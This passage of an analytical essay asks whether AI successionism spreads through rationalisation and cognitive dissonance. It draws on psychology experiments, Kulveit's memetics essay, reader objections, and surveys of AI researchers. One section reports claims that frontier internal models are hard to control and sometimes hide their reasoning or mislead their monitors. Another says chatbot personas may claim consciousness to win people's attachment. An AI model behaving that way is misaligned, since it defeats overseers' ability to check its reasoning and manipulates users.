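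In one experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (p = 0.04), and students told it was likely viewed them less favourably (p = 0.06, just short of significance). Both effects came from students who drove often.

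This result could occur without rationalisation. A law may pass because it is good, so someone who reads that it will definitely take effect may infer that officials found few objections to it. That person would be changing their mind because they had learned something about the law.

Laurin and colleagues designed their second experiment to rule this out. They told 258 US residents about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Most of the participants then read about a government plan to ban it, set in the United States for half of them and in India for the other half. The ban was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to become law. An Indian ban is also evidence that officials think the practice is dangerous, but it doesn't restrict drivers in the United States. If participants were only inferring that any law that passes must be good, the Indian ban should have changed their attitudes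 too.

Among participants who read about India, the groups did not differ by more than chance could explain. Among those who read about the United States, people facing a ban that was certain reported caring less about using a phone while driving than the control group did, while people facing a ban that was very likely or somewhat likely reported caring more.

The India condition does not fully rule out inference, since American officials presumably know more about American roads than Indian officials do. But a proposal that will probably pass is hardly evidence that phoning while driving is more valuable than people had thought, so reactance explains that half of the result better.

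Speed limits and phone bans are mild restrictions. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every restriction that was certain to take effect, and gave the example of a sudden announcement that the state would arrange all marriages. The end of humanity is at least as hard to accept, so people may not respond to it as they do to a speed limit.

### Likelihood, certainty or arrival

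The two pairs of experiments seem to conflict. Students who read that a large fee increase was 80 per cent likely disliked it less than those who read that it was 20 per cent likely, but a very likely phone ban provoked a backlash.

Both findings could be correct, because the researchers made different comparisons. Every student in the tuition experiment read a forecast, so Kay and colleagues could compare an 80 per cent chance with a 20 per cent chance, but they had no group without a forecast. Suppose people rate an unwelcome change at 5 if they have heard nothing about its chances, 3 if it has a 20 per cent chance, 4 if it has an 80 per cent chance and 6 if it is certain. Kay and colleagues would then find that approval rises with likelihood, from 3 to 4. Laurin and colleagues would find that people rate a likely change below the control group's 5 and a certain one above it. In the phone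 experiment, the very likely ban provoked slightly less reactance than the somewhat likely one, which is consistent with this pattern, but chance could easily explain the difference.

The two kinds of event also differ in whether they threaten people's freedom, which is what provokes reactance. A fee increase costs students money and an election may give them a president they dislike, but neither forbids them to do something they were doing before. Succession would be an unwelcome outcome for most people and would also end their freedom to decide humanity's future, so it could provoke either response.

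Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, later found that approval can rise even after an outcome has become practically certain. Her *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) describes three field studies of attitudes just before and just after an expected change took effect. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 people in San Francisco the day before the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles and 50 people the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favourably.

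She then studied a ban on smoking in Ontario's parks and on its restaurant patios, surveying 127 smokers two days before it took effect and 121 two days after. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the smokers had already reported how often they smoked in those places. Those surveyed again before the ban repeated their earlier figures, but those surveyed after it gave lower ones. The second group seems to have persuaded themselves that they were losing less.

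In the third study, 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January 2017 and again within three days after it. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many participants had become more positive about him as had become more negative. Opinions also improved among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disapproved of his performance at the ceremony.

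Laurin could not randomize when a law or a presidency began, so other events in the same week may have influenced people. The water-bottle study was also very small and compared different people before and after the law took effect. The inauguration study is more informative because it followed the same people. In mid-January hardly anyone doubted that Trump would become president, so his chances cannot have risen much in the following week, yet people's opinion of him improved once he took office.

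Approval might therefore rise steadily as an outcome becomes more likely, jump when it becomes certain, or jump when it arrives. To see what each possibility implies for succession, suppose that full adaptation would add 60 points to S1 for the person who began with H at +100 and S1 at −20. The figures are invented, and only their direction matters.

| When approval changes | Someone who thinks succession 80 per cent likely | Someone who is certain of it |
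|---|---|---|
| Steadily with likelihood | S1 rises to +28 | S1 rises to +40 |
| At certainty, with reactance below it | H rises, for example to +200 | S1 rises to +40 |
| On arrival | No change | No change until succession begins |

If approval rises steadily as an outcome seems more likely, people who think succession is probable should already be partly reconciled to it, and should become a little more so with each forecast that makes it seem likelier. But they should be its most determined opponents if approval changes only once the outcome seems certain.

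In that case, people who had accepted succession could come to oppose it once they learned that it was not quite certain. This would be a strong form of what Elster called release from adaptive preferences. Laurin and colleagues suggested that something similar happened in the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, when people who had thought their own regime permanent saw similar ones fall.

If people come to approve of a change only once it takes effect, rationalisation cannot yet explain much enthusiasm for succession, because succession has not happened. But AI could take over human work and decisions gradually, and people might come to accept each step as it took effect. The exception would be the last step under S2, the future of unfeeling machines, because nobody would be left to rationalise it.

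### Outcomes that people cannot undo

A person can be certain that something will happen and still hope to reverse it afterwards. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Surgeons can reverse some of these operations. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) compared 41 patients whose colostomy or similar operation was reversible with 30 whose operation was permanent.

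| | After one week | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 |
| Life satisfaction (1 to 7), reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Quality of life (0 to 10), reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

The patients whose condition was permanent became happier, and those who could hope for a reversal did not. The decline in the second group could have been due to chance, but the changes in the two groups differed significantly on both measures. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they still have a chance of escaping it.

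The study did not assign patients at random, although anatomy mostly determines whether a surgeon can reverse the operation. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end. The researchers also excluded scores from patients whose operation had already been reversed, so the reversible group at six months consisted of people still waiting, perhaps for longer than they had hoped.

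Some patients do not think that hope makes things worse. In interviews for *Experiences and coping with the altered body image in digestive stoma patients*, people with a temporary stoma said that expecting a reversal helped them cope. One was sure that a permanent stoma would have been more depressing, though that patient could only guess. Another, whose surgeon would not guarantee the result of a reversal, preferred to keep the stoma because it had "already become part of me". This patient had adapted, but the risk of another operation was also a good reason to keep it.

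People often guess wrongly how being able to reverse a choice will affect their feelings about it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught photography to 64 Harvard students, who each made two prints and gave one away. Some could swap prints within the next few days, while others had to make a final choice. Students who could not swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than students who could. A separate group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

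In a second experiment, 60 students ranked nine art posters and then took home either their third or their fourth choice. They learned whether they could exchange it only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, only those who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. When the researchers described this experiment to other people, most of them wanted the version that allowed exchanges, which would probably have left them less satisfied.

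These students chose between two pleasant things, and most kept the one they already liked better. Losing the alternative strengthened their preference but did not reverse it. The colostomy patients had suffered a real loss, but Smith and colleagues asked how satisfied they were with their lives, not whether they would rather have kept a healthy bowel. People can adapt to a permanent loss without considering it an improvement.

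### Doubts about dissonance research

Kay and colleagues, like Kulveit in his essay on successionism, relied partly on the theory of cognitive dissonance. One of the standard experiments behind that theory, the induced-compliance method, recently failed a large test. In this method, participants write an essay in favour of something they oppose. The theory predicts that those who felt free to refuse will move further towards the essay's position than those who had no choice, because they have no excuse for what they wrote and changing their view reduces their discomfort.

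Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, modelled their test on a 1983 experiment with only ten students in each group, which had found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Researchers in 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants, most of whom considered an increase in tuition fees. Some chose to write in favour of the increase, some did so because the researchers told them to, and others wrote about a neutral subject. Attitudes did not differ significantly between those who had a choice and those who did not, but both groups became less hostile to the increase than people who wrote the neutral essay.

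The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes Willem Sleegers, who led the project with David Vaidis, as saying that this shift "tends to support the core hypothesis" of dissonance theory. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks of reasons for a fee increase may find some of them convincing without feeling any discomfort.

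Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones objected that participants in the low-choice group had not felt very constrained. These participants rated their freedom at the middle of the scale on average, so they too may have felt enough dissonance to change their attitudes. That would explain why attitudes in both groups changed by similar amounts.

In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) agreed that low-choice participants had usually felt less free in earlier experiments than in the replication. But they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice participants had felt even freer. They added that psychologists have never agreed how little choice a person must feel for the dissonance to disappear. If critics can set that level after seeing the results, no result could count against the theory. Sleegers and colleagues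 do not claim to have refuted the theory, since they tested only one of its methods.

The replication does not directly undermine the experiments on elections and driving laws, because their participants had done nothing they needed to justify. It is more relevant to people who work on AI and come to approve of what they are building.

Small groups weaken those other experiments, as they do the older dissonance research. Most of the earlier induced-compliance studies that Sleegers and colleagues list had 10 to 25 people per condition. The groups in the experiments by Kay, Laurin, Gilbert and their colleagues mostly had 12 to 35. Vaidis and colleagues cite 0.43 standard deviations as a typical effect in social psychology. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that size between two groups, researchers need about 85 people in each. With 25 in each, their chance is roughly one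 in three. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because only an unusually large difference will reach statistical significance.

Another dispute concerns the free-choice method, which Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate several items, choose between two of them and rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that the method would produce this pattern even if preferences never changed, because ratings are imprecise and a choice reveals information about preferences that the first ratings missed.

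Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for one record and 5 for another, but she happens to rate both at 6 the first time. When she has to choose, she takes the first record because she likes it more. If her second ratings are accurate, they will be 7 and 5. The gap between her ratings has grown from 0 to 2, although her liking for each record hasn't changed.

In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was incorrect as stated, though they could recover part of it. They also noted that the gap grows in experiments with blind choices, where the problem should not arise. In one of these, *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, people's ratings of holiday destinations changed after a choice that their existing preferences could not have guided. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman later conducted a meta-analysis of experiments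 that avoid the artefact, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, and concluded that choosing does change what people prefer.

Chen and Risen's objection also mostly does not apply to Gilbert and Ebert's poster experiment. Everyone in it chose a poster before learning whether they could exchange it, so the choices should have revealed about as much about participants' preferences in one group as in the other. The objection does not apply to the election and tuition experiments, because their participants did not choose anything.

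### Opinion of AI as it advances

Americans became more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, although one might expect them to have warmed to it as it advanced if people came to like whatever seemed likely. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who think that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent, and the share who expect it to reduce the number of American jobs within a decade rose from 73 to 79 per cent. Both shares rose most among adults under 30, by 11 and 13 percentage points respectively.

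Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. These figures come from a single survey in February 2026, so they cannot show whether opinion was changing.

Simple sweet-lemon rationalisation does not predict Gallup's results. Reactance might explain them, if people see AI's effects on their lives as likely but not yet settled. But people who come to expect AI to destroy jobs also have an ordinary reason to think it harmful. Some people may still have rationalised, and opinion might have fallen further if they hadn't. Opinion was about as negative in 2023, when 40 per cent thought that AI did more harm than good, so the change in 2026 reversed an earlier improvement. None of these questions was about the replacement of humanity,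 which people might judge quite differently from the loss of jobs.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no date. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on responses such as retraining and limits on automation.

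The forecasts had little effect. Taken together, they made people modestly more worried about unemployment, but only the 2060 forecast did so significantly on its own, perhaps because it seemed more credible. Participants hardly changed their estimates of when automation would come or their support for government action.

This experiment provides little evidence on whether people come to like what they think is unavoidable ("sweet lemons"). Menon and Zhang varied the forecasts of when AI would arrive, but not whether anyone could prevent it. They asked people about worry and policy, but not whether the outcome would be good. The forecasts also barely changed what people expected, so the experiment could not show much about how a change in expectations affects people's values.

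None of the researchers discussed here varied how inevitable people thought AI succession was and then asked whether it would be good. An experiment that did this would need three groups, told that succession was avoidable, very likely or certain, and a control group told nothing about its chances. Without the control group, the experimenters could not tell reactance from weak rationalisation. Participants would have to rate H and S1 separately, since a higher rating for S1 might be only reconciliation. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups would require about 390 people in each, or nearly 1,600 in all. The experimenters would also have to make the forecasts believable. Menon and Zhang could barely change people's minds about when machines would take their jobs, and it would be much harder to convince anyone in a few paragraphs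 that the end of humanity is certain.

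## Cognitive dissonance as an explanation of successionism

Jan Kulveit, who researches AI safety at Charles University in Prague, has tried to explain the appeal of successionism through cognitive dissonance. He published *The Memetics of AI Successionism* in October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. Memetics treats ideas a little like genes, in that people copy ideas from one another, often with small changes, and some versions spread further than others. Kulveit thinks successionist ideologies are "both false and dangerous", but he mainly asks why they might spread whether or not they are true. He offers an argument and examples but no data.

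### How relieving tension helps an idea to spread

Some ideas spread because they improve people's lives, some because they come with an instruction to convert others, and some because they suit social media algorithms. Kulveit concentrates on ideas that spread because they relieve tension. He describes tension in terms of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. A person can reduce these errors by learning, for example, that a certain kind of dark cloud brings rain. Kulveit understands cognitive dissonance as a contradiction between two of a person's own models of the world.

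One reader replied that the conflict is usually between a prediction and a wish, because people want to be the hero of the story. If so, the tension resembles the frustration of Elster's fox.

When many people feel the same tension, an idea that relieves it can spread widely without anyone having designed it. People recombine old ideas and share the results, and others repeat the combinations that make them feel better. Kulveit describes five tensions that AI creates. He doesn't say which of them depend on believing that succession is inevitable, but only one clearly does.

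| Tension | What clashes | Does it require a belief in inevitability? |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's dilemma | AI developers know the arguments that AI may escape human control, and want to think of themselves as good | No |
| Sadness at obsolescence | People value their own abilities and achievements, and expect AI to make these matter less | Partly, since they must expect AI to keep advancing |
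| Dread of catastrophe | People want the future to be worth something, and fear that it will not be | No, since a modest probability is frightening enough |
| The wrong side of history | People want to be on the winning side, and humanity's side seems to be losing | Yes |
| Faith in progress | Technology has improved life for centuries, and the warnings about AI say that this time it may not | No |

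The builder's dilemma is worse for people who think succession is avoidable, because their own work might determine whether it happens. Believing that succession is inevitable relieves this tension rather than causing it.

This complicates Elster's reversal test. If a treaty made H, the future in which humanity continues, look secure, people would no longer need to favour succession to be on the winning side. But an engineer who had spent ten years on the technology might still need to think well of it, and so might go on preferring S1, the future of conscious successors. The test would then miss a preference that dissonance had produced.

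Some successionist ideas relieve the tensions by devaluing humanity. They dwell on human cruelty or on what people have done to animals and the environment. Kulveit quotes a post in which Daniel Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. This is sour grapes, because losing humanity is less dreadful if humanity is worth little. Other ideas are sweet lemons, which elevate the successor, for instance by comparing the defence of humanity with racism or by calling AIs our children. Kulveit adds that ethics is so hard that clever people can construct a plausible argument for almost anything, and most listeners cannot tell a good argument from a bad one.

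Declaring the outcome inevitable works differently, because it leaves the value of H and S1 unchanged. It implies that resistance is pointless, that the builder is not to blame, and that defeat was fated.

Kulveit also argues that successionists draw on an older admiration for power and for the strong who replace the weak, which he associates with Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. His example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, is less convincing. It paraphrases the Futurist Filippo Marinetti, who also co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, but the passage Kulveit quotes celebrates human mastery of technology, whereas successionists expect AI to replace humans.

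### Other beliefs that relieve the same tensions

Kulveit regards successionism as a less common but unsurprising response to the unease that AI developers can feel. He lists more popular justifications: that it is better if the good guys build advanced AI, that people have to be close to its development to make it safer, or that the risk is not that high. These let a developer carry on with a good conscience while still ranking H first.

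Dissonance might explain why a particular engineer wanted comfort, but it does not explain why the engineer found it in successionism when easier comforts were available. Successionism may be easier to maintain when the news about AI is bad. Those who say the risk is low have to defend their estimate, and those who trust their own company must keep believing that it is better than its rivals and can control what it builds. Someone who regards the machine as a worthy heir can give up these beliefs and stay calm. If that is right, successionism should become more common among developers as the other justifications become harder to believe.

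### Spread and formation

Elster explains how an individual comes to devalue something they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour, while Kulveit explains why a belief of this kind, in this case successionism, spreads among many people. The person who first proposed the belief may still have had evidence for it.

Hans Moravec wrote *Mind Children* when few people expected machines to replace them soon. He may have come to see machines as offspring through argument or imagination, without any distress to relieve. If engineers repeat the idea today because it comforts them, Kulveit's account is correct about how the idea spreads but doesn't explain how Moravec came to hold it.

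An opinion can also become more common in a group without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people join an AI company and 50 of them already favour succession. The work frightens the other 950, and half of them leave over the next few years. The 50 successionists now make up about 9.5 per cent of the 525 remaining recruits, up from 5 per cent. Tension has nearly doubled their share, but none of them has an adaptive preference as a result, because they all favoured succession before they joined.

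Chatbots might spread successionist ideas too. Kulveit points out that a chatbot persona can gain attention and resources from people by claiming to be conscious or by forming a bond with them, which gives such personas an advantage where nobody moderates them. AI companies discourage this because they want their products to seem harmless. He expects chatbots mostly to promote softer ideas, such as partnership between humans and AI, and thinks the overall effect is unclear. Someone who came to believe in AI rights through a chatbot they had grown fond of would be closer to successionism, and could have got there without grieving over humanity's future.

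Another reader of the essay wondered how much it would lose if Kulveit dropped memetics and wrote only about motivated reasoning. It would still explain why an uneasy engineer finds certain arguments attractive, but it would no longer cover the engineers who leave, the chatbots, or the fact that most people choose from ideas that others have already worked out. But Kulveit deliberately sets individual people aside, so nobody can use his essay to show that a given successionist has an adaptive preference. Showing that would still require the personal history that Elster asked for.

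### Objections from readers

In a comment on Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that people underrate the forces that spread ideas, but he called the essay a small step backwards. He said it was bad form to psychologise one's opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three posts: a neutral one about how ideologies spread, one arguing against successionism, and one applying the first to the second. He also thought someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and that people worried about AI had in effect developed a new weapon against their opponents.

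Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the belief that AI will bring doom. He had notes on these but nothing close to a draft. In his experience, readers do not see the point of an abstract account without a case study. He conceded that he could have used several examples.

Ngo is right that the explanation applies easily to other views. One reader suggested that a very high estimate of the chance of doom might be the comfortable belief. Further bad news hardly hurts people who already expect the worst, and they need not fear that their own failure will decide the outcome. This does not show that Kulveit is wrong about successionists, since they and the people who expect doom may both be relieving tension. But anyone who uses his account against only one group needs a further reason.

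Kulveit answers some successionist arguments in an appendix. He says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession may eventually be desirable, then argue as if they had shown that the forms likely to come by default are good. He also allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over control after long reflection. A reader objected that this concedes too much, because many people would not want their descendants to dwindle to nothing, no matter how wise humanity became.

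Another commenter argued that explaining people's views almost entirely by their wish to reduce dissonance leaves out the possibility that they reasoned well, and so risks undermining nearly every belief. The commenter appealed to process reliabilism, usually understood as the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. One could tell a similar story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. The commenter thought that most people on either side were moved largely by arguments about value, consciousness and the long-term future.

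Kulveit answered that he does not explain most beliefs by dissonance. The rule that drivers stop at red lights, for example, spreads because it is useful. He argued that successionism needs another explanation because it does not help people predict events, control the physical world or coordinate with others. Its ingredients also seem too unpopular to make it spread, since misanthropy is unattractive and few people yet extend moral concern to AI. He did not accept that the arguments for it were good enough to account for its spread. People can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any view about ethics or the far future, so he expects many to choose reasons that suit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes.

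This reply answers the charge that Kulveit undermines all belief, but it conflicts with his aim of explaining the spread of successionism without judging whether it is true. His main reason for preferring dissonance to persuasion as an explanation is that the arguments for successionism are poor. A reader who finds those arguments strong doesn't need his explanation, so Kulveit would still have to argue with Ngo's hypothetical opponent about succession itself.

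Perhaps the most damaging objection is that successionists may not feel the tension at all. One commenter accused Kulveit of "typical-minding", or assuming that other people's minds work like his own. In the commenter's view, successionists took it for granted that progress is good and did not seriously consider the drawbacks, so they never had any fear or sadness about AI to relieve.

A comment by another LessWrong user suggests that such people exist. Responding to *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 post from the blog No Set Gauge, the user disagreed with successionism but felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of posthuman AIs. The user cared about personal survival, not about a line of descendants. Kulveit could reply that the user is indifferent because they have already relieved the dissonance. But if he says that of everyone who reports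 no distress, no such report could be evidence against his explanation.

### What would count against the account

Another commenter similarly complained that almost everyone interested in memetics wants a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong. Such people gain nothing from running experiments or making predictions that could fail, so they do neither.

Kulveit's broadest forecast is open to this criticism. He writes that some ideology will arise to relieve the tension over AI, and that the question is which one. Successionists already existed when he wrote this, and he did not say how many more to expect or by when. But researchers could check his claim that the dissonance is stronger the closer people are, both in time and in their social circle, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

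If successionism spreads because it relieves this dissonance, as Kulveit proposes, it should be more common among people who build advanced AI than among similar engineers who do not. Among the builders, it should be more common in those who take the dangers seriously, since they have more dissonance to relieve. Kulveit's explanation would be weaker if either pattern were absent or reversed. At least some of these people should also have adopted the view after they entered the field. If nearly all of them already held it, dissonance might still have driven other people out, but it could not have converted those who stayed.

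Even a clear difference between AI developers and other engineers would not rule out another explanation. *Alignment and succession* traces successionism to the culture around AI development. According to the paper, people in San Francisco see human misery in the streets and gleaming machines driving past it, and may conclude that humans need replacing. Many scientists and programmers have an almost religious feeling for mathematics as a purer world than ours. Some people also prefer impersonal procedures to human judgement, and some take the noble tradition of widening moral concern so far that they lose sight of individual human lives. These influences could lead people to successionism even if they felt no guilt or fear.

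Culture and cognitive dissonance both predict that successionism will be common near the AI companies, so researchers would need to study groups for which the predictions differ. They could compare AI developers who live outside San Francisco with pure mathematicians who have nothing to do with AI, and who therefore share the love of abstraction without facing the builder's dilemma. If the mathematicians were more successionist, culture would be the better explanation.

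Such comparisons would need large samples, because successionists are probably a small minority. If 4 per cent of the mathematicians and 8 per cent of the developers favoured succession, researchers would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Kulveit also hopes that his essay will work as a "weak antibody", since people who know they are under pressure to find a comforting story may become more wary of one. In Colburn's terms, he is assuming that the influence is covert, so that it stops working on people who learn about it. Researchers could test this by giving the essay to a randomly chosen half of a group of successionists and measuring whether they lost more confidence in their view than the other half. But Kulveit told Ngo that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken it almost regardless of which ideology it is. If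 so, the successionists might lose confidence even if good arguments had led them to their view, and the experiment would not show what had first convinced them.

### Alarm inside the AI companies

Some of the people closest to advanced AI are not at peace with it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others say companies should stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks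 were.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Kulveit's account is consistent with the people under the most pressure calling for a halt rather than celebrating their successors. He predicts only that the tension will be strongest among them, and expects successionism to be one of the less common ways to resolve it. People can also reduce dissonance by changing what they do, as Festinger's smoker could by quitting. Some AI researchers have quit their jobs. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and before that at OpenAI, helped set off a public argument about the risk of extinction. The employees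 who want training to stop are trying to change what their whole company does. They presumably think it could stop, so they have little reason to support succession in order to be on the winning side of history.

The sources are also not a random sample. Frightened employees have a reason to speak to a journalist that colleagues who have quietly come to welcome succession lack. Mills could have found two dozen alarmed people whether successionists made up 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the staff.

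The report doesn't support Kulveit's account either. It shows that some insiders feel the kind of distress he describes, but not that anyone has relieved it by coming to favour succession. The distress can also be explained without dissonance. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give their monitors a misleading version of it, and a sensible person would worry about that. If both calm and alarmed employees counted as evidence for Kulveit, we couldn't use opinion in the companies to judge whether he was right.

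Changes in developers' beliefs over time would be more informative. The events that alarmed these employees also make it harder to believe that the risk is low or that the good guys have it under control. If many developers stopped believing those things but kept building AI, and successionism still did not spread among them, Kulveit's account would look much weaker.

### What AI researchers think of succession

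The large surveys of AI researchers have asked about related subjects, but not whether succession would be good. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of thousands of researchers, the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome like human extinction, or 10 per cent in one version of the question. This fits Kulveit's assumption that most people who advance AI know the arguments about its risks, but it does not show that the risks distress them. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which researchers coded thousands of written answers by hand. Most respondents had more varied, immediate and social concerns than extinction. This gives some support to the commenter who thought many people in AI never feel the dread.

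*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They should not all be counted as opponents of succession, since Faggella, who favours succession, also favours international cooperation over an arms race. Equally, a researcher may oppose any slowdown because they expect AI to cure diseases, not because they favour succession.

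Without figures, writers have relied on impressions, which differ widely. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* calls replacement by autonomous AI "wildly popular" in Silicon Valley and cites virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think wiping people out would be good. The Nation (2026) describes such views as religious orthodoxy in Silicon Valley. According to *Alignment and succession*, successionists still seem few, though their influence is growing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says the idea has gained momentum, but it cites Sigal Samuel's Vox article for this, so the two are not independent observations.

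People dispute whom the label covers, which may explain some of the disagreement. A useful survey would ask researchers to compare S1 directly with H, and would ask separately how likely they think each is. It would also ask when they first expected succession and when they first favoured it, although they may not remember the order correctly. It would have to be anonymous, since few employees would want their colleagues to know that they hoped for succession.

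## How much an endorsement counts as evidence

Suppose an anonymous survey found that 30 per cent of the people who build advanced AI rank S1 (conscious successors) above H (humanity continues). Some readers would see this as a reason to welcome succession, because people who build AI know a lot about it. Others would dismiss it, because many of these people think succession is unavoidable and may have come to like it for that reason. How much the survey counts as evidence for anyone else depends on whether the endorsers offer an argument, an intuition that serves as a premise, or only their word that succession would be good, meaning better than H.

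### Argument, intuition and testimony

An engineer who endorses succession might argue that there could be far more AIs than there have ever been people, that their lives could be better than ours, and that it does not matter who is alive as long as total well-being is higher. Anyone can check this argument without knowing anything about her. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, succession is good, even if she first thought of the argument to cheer herself up.

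Rejecting it because of the sleepless night would commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some people have suggested that this explains his views on alienation. Kahane replies that even if it does, a critic still has to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for those views.

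The engineer may have no further reason for her premise that it does not matter who is alive, except that it seems right to her. She is then relying on an intuition. Kahane thinks that reasons for value judgements always run out somewhere, leaving people with only intuitions to appeal to. If the engineer's intuition came from something unconnected with the truth, her premise has no support. The philosopher Roger Crisp advises people to ask whether an intuition comes from their upbringing, from authority or from their own likes and dislikes. A successionist could also ask whether the intuition came from giving up on H.

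Philosophers disagree about whether intuitions serve as evidence at all. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch have argued that experimental findings about intuitions are irrelevant to how philosophy should be done. Egler (2019) disputes this in *No hope for the Irrelevance Claim*. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, explaining away the engineer's intuition doesn't weaken her argument, but she needs a different defence of her premise.

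A listener who has never given up on H may share the engineer's intuition that it does not matter who is alive. That listener can accept the premise based on their own intuition, whatever caused the engineer to accept it.

The engineer might instead say only that she has worked on these systems for twenty years, has thought hard about succession and is convinced that it would be good. This is testimony, and a listener who cannot follow the technical arguments may reasonably give it some weight, as patients do with a doctor's opinion. How much weight it deserves depends on whether she would have said something different if succession were bad. If she would have endorsed it either way, her endorsement is not evidence that succession would be good, even if she happens to be right.

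Testimony can also enter an argument as a premise. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models how wanting to believe one thing can distort related beliefs. People who want to think well of a politician, for instance, may misjudge the newspapers that report on him. Similarly, someone who wants S1 to be good may overestimate the chance that machines will be conscious. If the engineer puts that chance at 90 per cent and her listeners use her figure, they are trusting her judgement even though they are following an argument. They can avoid this by examining the evidence on machine consciousness themselves.

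### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument gives a reason to trust a belief less because its cause has no connection with its truth. It can therefore weaken the engineer's intuition and her testimony, but not an argument whose premises other people can check. Kahane sets out the general form:

1. Some process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth.
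3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

Tossing a coin is plainly an unreliable way to decide what to believe. So is the reasoning of a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much.

A belief is not defective merely because something caused it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who remembers that a friend's new baby is called Owen and therefore believes the baby is a boy. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. An engineer's long experience with machine minds might likewise both cause her opinion and give her good reason to hold it.

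To establish (1), a critic has to show that the loss of hope for H explains the engineer's endorsement without leaving room for anything that tracks the truth. Finding an irrelevant event somewhere in the history of the belief is not enough. Kahane remarks that if Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe the theory of relativity, but this is no reason to doubt the theory. Losing hope for H may similarly have led the engineer to read about machine minds, and what she read might then have persuaded her. Good reasons that she found later could also sustain the belief, unless the same need for comfort led her to accept them.

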